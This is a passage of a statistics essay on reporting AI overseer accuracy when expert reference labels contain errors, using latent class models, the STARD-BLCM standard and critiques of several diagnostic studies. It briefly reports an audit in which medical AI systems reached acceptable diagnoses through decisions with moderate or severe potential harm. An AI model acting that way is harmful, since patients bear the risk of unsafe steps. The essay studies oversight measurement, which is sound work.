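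A team that can't pin down its expert's error rates may still be able to set limits on them. Chen and colleagues show how such limits bound the prevalence without assuming independent errors. If a judge flags a share m of items, and has a sensitivity of at least a and a specificity of at least b, then

(m + b − 1)/b ≤ π ≤ m/a

with the results cut off at 0 and 1. The upper limit holds because the judge flags at least a share a of the positive items, so m can't be less than a · π. The lower limit follows from the same argument applied to the items that the judge doesn't flag.

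In the toxicity data, GPT-4 flagged 56.2% of the items. If its sensitivity is at least the measured 79.5% and its specificity at least the measured 87.1%, the prevalence is between 49.7% and 70.7%, which includes the adjudicated 65%. Chen and colleagues recommend using lower confidence limits instead, since the measured rates may be too high by chance. This widens the range to 46.8% to 74.4%. Adding the other two models' verdicts and limits did not narrow it. If the team had stored only the number of models that flagged each item, the range based on the measured rates would have been 34.8% to 73.1%, because the team could not have relied on the most accurate model.

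The bounds fail if the judge performs worse on the new items than on the items used to measure the limits. Chen and colleagues also advise measuring the limits on separate items from those used to calculate m.

Limits on the expert's accuracy also limit the overseer's. The overseer's accuracy and its rate of agreement with the expert differ only because of items the expert gets wrong, so the gap between them can't exceed the expert's error rate, however much the two make the same errors. If they agree on 80% of items and the expert is known to be 90% accurate, the overseer's accuracy is between 70% and 90%. If their errors were also independent, it would be exactly 87.5%.

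In practice, the team has to estimate the expert's accuracy. If the expert gets 45 of 50 known answers right, the one-sided 95% lower confidence limit is about 80%, and the overseer's accuracy could be anywhere from 60% to 100%. With 450 right out of 500, the limit rises to about 87.5%, and the overseer's range narrows from 40 points to 25, running from 67.5% to 92.5%. Even with unlimited known answers, the range would still be 20 points wide, because the team would learn how often the expert errs but not which of those errors the overseer repeats.

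## How to report an estimate that depends on its prior

Suppose the team in the running example has 400 items, 80% agreement, a uniform prior for the overseer and a prior for the expert based on 45 right answers out of 50. The posterior median for the overseer's accuracy is 89%, with a 95% interval from 81% to 98%. A reader who sees only these figures can't know that the verdicts fit any accuracy from 80% to 100%, or that the estimate's position within that range depends mostly on the expert's 50 known answers.

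### What to include

| Item to report | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|
| The count of items for every pattern of verdicts | To refit the model with another prior and to test its assumptions |
| The number of unknowns, including covariances, and of free frequencies | To see whether the data could identify the model |
| Identified quantities, such as the agreement rate, with ordinary intervals | To see what the experiment measured directly |
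| The identification region and the assumptions behind it | To see what would stay unknown with unlimited items |
| Each prior and its source | To judge whether it describes these experts |
| Prior and posterior side by side | To see which beliefs changed |
| Results over a range of priors fixed in advance | To see how far the conclusion depends on the choice |
| The tipping point | To apply a different opinion of the expert |
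| The interval now and with unlimited items | To decide whether more items are worth buying |

Most of this fits in one paragraph and a small table.

### The medical standard and how studies follow it

Medical and veterinary researchers have had a reporting standard for these models, STARD-BLCM, since 2017. It adapts an older checklist for studies in which the patients' disease status is known. *Reporting guidelines for diagnostic accuracy studies that use Bayesian latent class models* (Kostoulas, Nielsen and colleagues, 2017) explains the changes. Researchers must define the condition that the latent class stands for and describe the model and its assumptions. They must also report and justify the priors in both the main and sensitivity analyses, which matters more when the model is not identifiable. One reason for the standard was a meta-analysis in which 28% of latent class studies gave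 no evidence of checking the assumptions or the fit.

WOAH, the World Organisation for Animal Health, lists STARD-BLCM among the published reporting standards for test accuracy studies. But the EQUATOR Network's *STARD-BLCM* entry warns that reporting guidelines can show only whether a study was reported well, not whether it was designed well.

In *Accuracy of Tests for Diagnosis of Animal Tuberculosis*, Gomez-Buendia, Pozo and colleagues (2023) checked 25 latent class studies against the standard. On average the studies met 81% of the applicable items, but seven had no sensitivity analysis for their priors, and only three explained their sample size. A sample size calculation would show a team if no number of animals could give the precision it wants. Of the 14 studies published after the standard came out, three attached the checklist and four more included a statement that they had followed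 it.

The other 18 studies tested their priors by replacing informative priors with diffuse ones. This checks only one alternative, and a diffuse prior is not neutral.

Some newer studies state what their data can't determine. *Diagnostic sensitivity of formalin-fixed faecal microscopy for the detection of soil-transmitted helminths* compares three tests with correlated errors and states that its model has 13 parameters but only seven degrees of freedom, so it needs outside information on at least six parameters. *Evaluation of detection methods for Echinococcus multilocularis in wild canids* attaches the checklist and gives each prior with its basis in earlier studies and expert opinion. It uses Beta(4, 1) for every specificity, so a reader can see that each of these priors carries only as much weight as data from five animals.

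*Diagnostic accuracy of three tests for Salmonella Typhi infection in adult patients* also says that it conforms to the standard. It reports seven unknowns and seven free frequencies, and explains that it used uniform priors because no reliable information was available. Its methods and results describe no alternative priors. It defines the latent condition as the presence of the bacterium's antigen or of antibodies to it at any concentration. This definition is broader than acute typhoid fever, for which the paper recommends one of the tests, because antibodies can remain from a past infection.

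The paper also reports the counts for all eight patterns of results, so readers can check its assumption of independent errors. If the three tests erred independently and were all better than chance, any two would be positive together more often than if they were unrelated. The Widal test and the antigen test were both positive for 37 of the 376 patients. About 41 would be expected if the two tests were unrelated, and the paper's estimates imply about 49. Chance could explain a gap of this size, but it is a reason to doubt independence. The paper's overall check of fit did not reveal this problem.

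### A posterior close to its prior

Hemorrhagic septicemia is a bacterial disease of cattle and buffaloes. In *Validation of a Novel ELISA for the Diagnosis of Hemorrhagic Septicemia*, Singhla, Tankaew and Sthitmatee (2020) tested 1,236 dairy cows in Thailand with both a new antibody test (ELISA) and an established one (IHA). Both tests were positive for 636 cows, only the ELISA for 265, only the IHA for 224, and neither for 111.

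| | Most probable value under the prior | Posterior median and 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| ELISA sensitivity | 92.1% | 90.5% (83.2% to 95.4%) |
| ELISA specificity | 71.9% | 70.8% (60.8% to 79.8%) |
| IHA sensitivity | 36.0% | 77.0% (70.8% to 84.1%) |
| IHA specificity | 58.2% | 51.1% (36.8% to 66.3%) |
| Prevalence | 35.7% | 71.7% (62.7% to 82.6%) |

Singhla and colleagues note that the ELISA estimates stayed close to their priors and write that this "may indicate that the prior distributions were fit for the observed data". That reading is reasonable only if the data could have moved the estimates, and here they had little power to do so. Because the model allows for correlated errors, it has seven unknowns (five in the table and two covariances). The data provide only three free frequencies, so the model is not identified.

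The counts fit exactly as well if the prevalence is 35.7%, its expected value under the prior, and the ELISA's specificity is 38%. In that case, the IHA's sensitivity is 76%, its specificity is 34%, and the two tests' errors are independent. The data therefore don't favor the table's ELISA specificity of 70.8% over 38%.

Taken together, the priors fitted the data poorly. Their most probable values imply that 51% of cows would test positive on the ELISA and 40% on the IHA, but 73% and 70% did. Some estimates therefore had to move away from their priors, and because of the priors' relative strengths, the prevalence and the IHA's sensitivity moved most.

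The paper's conclusion that the ELISA is better than the IHA on both measures comes almost entirely from the priors, which already rated the ELISA higher on both. The counts are almost symmetric, and swapping the labels on the two tests would only exchange the two counts of disagreement, 265 and 224. In the raw table, the tests agreed on 60.4% of the cows, while two unrelated tests with the same positive rates would have agreed on 59.0%. I would have put that comparison in the abstract.

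The running example behaves in the same way. These are the medians and 95% intervals with the prior based on the expert's record:

| | Prior | Posterior, 400 items | Posterior, unlimited items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 69% (51% to 90%) | 80% (76% to 84%) | 80% |
| Expert's accuracy | 89% (79% to 96%) | 89% (81% to 95%) | 89% (81% to 95%) |
| Overseer's accuracy | 75% (51% to 99%) | 89% (81% to 98%) | 89% (83% to 98%) |

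The expert's row hardly changes, but the data haven't confirmed the prior. If the expert were really 97% accurate and the overseer 82%, the agreement rate would still be 80% and the table would look the same.

A large change from prior to posterior is just as easy to misinterpret. In the tuberculosis studies, Gomez-Buendia and colleagues found a median overlap between priors and posteriors of 61% for sensitivity and 30% for specificity. They correctly attribute the shift to the data, but the overlap alone can't show whether the estimates were identified.

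### Robustness, fit and convergence

Singhla and colleagues also replaced their priors with uniform ones, which lowered the IHA's estimated specificity from 52.3% to 33.1%. Most other estimates changed by less than 20%, and the paper says this confirmed the model's robustness. The paper doesn't make clear whether they replaced the priors one at a time or all together. Replacing them one at a time is a weak test in a model like this, because the remaining informative priors still constrain the estimates.

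They chose the model with correlated errors because it had a slightly lower deviance information criterion (26.9 instead of 29.0), a measure of fit with a penalty for complexity. Gómez-Buendia and Firestone, who built an online tool for fitting these models, call such comparisons unreliable for choosing covariance terms and recommend relying on biological plausibility, the available data, and whether the model converges and gives stable results. The paper also reports good convergence, but this only means that the sampler described the posterior accurately.

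A result can also be robust to the priors and still depend heavily on another assumption. Wei, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Community-acquired pneumonia identification from electronic health records*, applied four automated rules to 491,681 hospital admissions in Oxfordshire. With four judges per item and so many items, less informative priors made little difference. The assumptions about shared errors made much more:

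| Errors that may be correlated | Prevalence of pneumonia (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| None | 10.2% (10.1% to 10.4%) |
| Diagnostic codes with two other rules, among pneumonia patients | 12.9% (12.6% to 13.2%) |
| Diagnostic codes with all three other rules, among pneumonia patients | 13.6% (13.3% to 14.0%) |

None of these intervals overlap. Wei and colleagues had good reason to reject the first model, which fitted far worse than the others. But the 0.7-point interval around their preferred estimate leaves out the uncertainty about which errors are correlated. Treating missing measurements differently also gave estimates of 12.4% to 13.1%, outside that interval. Their discussion gives the prevalence as 12–14%, which is a better summary than the interval in the abstract.

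### How oversight studies describe their experts

Oversight studies usually explain who wrote the reference labels. They less often say how frequently those labels are wrong.

| Study | Reference | What it reports about errors in the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | Majority of three trained raters | A manual check of some labels, without a rate |
| Shi and colleagues | One reference answer per item | A requirement of at least 90% label accuracy |
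| Dekoninck and colleagues | Usually one expert judge | An error rate of about 5%, if errors are independent |
| Kim and colleagues | A label settled by one of the authors | A statement that it is not independent ground truth |
| Chen, Jiang and colleagues | Median of three clinicians' ratings, with some adjudication | Measures of agreement among the clinicians |

The last study, *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), audits the sequence of decisions that medical AI systems make as a patient's case unfolds. Its reference is unusually careful. Three annotators with clinical backgrounds rated each decision independently, and a senior physician resolved wide disagreements and any disputes over critical actions. Senior physicians also reviewed a random 10% of the remaining decisions. Among hospital cases where the AI reached an acceptable final diagnosis, 55.2% (95%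 interval 42.9% to 66.9%) included at least one decision with moderate or severe potential harm.

That interval covers the uncertainty from rating only a sample of cases, but it treats the clinicians' final ratings as correct. In a separate pilot, ten annotators rated the same 50 AI errors and agreed little on whether the potential harm was at least moderate (kappa = 0.16).

Counting cases with at least one harmful decision also magnifies mistakes in the ratings. The 96 hospital admissions contain 457 decision points, so on average nearly four decisions precede the final one. If the clinicians wrongly rated 5% of harmless decisions as harmful, with each error independent of the others, about one in six safe cases would count as unsafe.

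Chen, Jiang and colleagues openly acknowledge the disagreement, describing a safety rate as a claim about a stated standard and saying whose standard they used. This is right when clinicians disagree about what counts as moderate harm, because an error rate is meaningless until someone defines the correct answer. Under STARD-BLCM, studies should also provide such a definition. A study that has one can also report how often its experts depart from it.

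Agreement often stands in for accuracy when no such definition exists. Kim and colleagues' system uses agreement among three AI-written explanations as a proxy for their reliability. Because the models may share biases, Kim and colleagues also score each explanation on how well it separates examples that activate the feature from ones that don't. One of the three models that write explanations also does part of the scoring, so the scores are not fully independent either.

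### Two ways to write the same result

A team could report the running example like this:

> We used a Bayesian latent class model to correct for errors in the expert labels. The overseer's accuracy was 89% (95% credible interval 81% to 98%).

Both sentences are accurate, but most readers would conclude that the data had supplied the correction and that a larger study would narrow the interval. A better version is longer:

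> The overseer and the expert agreed on 320 of 400 two-answer questions (80%, 95% interval 76% to 84%). Both chose the first answer on 160 questions and the second on 160. Only the overseer chose the first on 40, and only the expert did on the other 40. Our model has two unknowns, the judges' accuracies, but the data provide only one informative frequency. If the judges' errors are independent and both judges are better than chance, 80% agreement is compatible with any overseer accuracy from 80% to 100%. Allowing for sampling error extends the range down to 77%. We estimate the overseer's accuracy at 89% (95% credible interval 81% to 98%), with a 79% probability that it is at least 85%. This estimate uses a uniform prior from 50% to 100% for the overseer and a Beta(46, 6) prior for the expert, who had answered 45 of 50 comparable questions correctly. We fixed both priors before comparing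 the verdicts. The expert's median accuracy was 89% before and after the analysis, and we can't tell from these data whether it is right. With a uniform prior for the expert from 90% to 100%, our estimate for the overseer would be 83%; with one from 80% to 90%, it would be 92%. If errors are independent and agreement is 80%, the overseer reaches 85% only if the expert is no more than 92.9% accurate (95% interval for this threshold 87.3% to 98.5%). If the overseer instead repeats half of the expert's errors, its accuracy is 80% whatever the expert's is. Unlimited questions of this kind would narrow our credible interval only from 17 points to 15.

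A team can use the last figure to decide what data to collect next. If the expert had correctly answered 450 of 500 questions with known answers, the interval would run from about 82% to 93% with the same 400 items. Testing the expert on 450 more such questions would therefore narrow the interval more than adding any number of items without known answers.

### Two objections

Decision-makers often ask for one number, and a report should give them one, as the model paragraph does. But people copy that number into slides and comparison tables without the explanation around it. A team can prevent some of this by putting the estimate, the prior and the tipping point in the same sentence: "The estimate is 89% if the expert is about as accurate as 45 out of 50 suggests, but below 85% if the expert is more than 92.9% accurate." Someone who knows the expert well can then act on the second half of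 the sentence without refitting the model.

If deploying an overseer that is less than 85% accurate would cause serious problems, the 79% probability that its accuracy is at least 85% is more useful than the median for deciding whether to deploy it.

Many decisions don't require the exact accuracy, which weakens the other objection, that full disclosure makes every result look empty. A range from 80% to 100% does look unimpressive next to a competitor's "89%". But if the errors are independent and the expert is better than chance, the overseer in the running example is almost certainly at least 75% accurate under any prior on the expert. With enough items, the team could also rank this overseer above the second one, which agreed with the expert less often.

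The pneumonia study supports such a conclusion. The estimated sensitivity of the hospital's diagnostic codes was 39% assuming independent errors and between 27% and 30% in the three models with correlated errors. In all four models the codes miss most cases of pneumonia, so a hospital shouldn't rely on them alone to count cases.

Disclosure will sometimes show that a study supports almost no conclusions, as with the comparison of the two cattle tests. Without the counts, readers could not have known how little that comparison supported.
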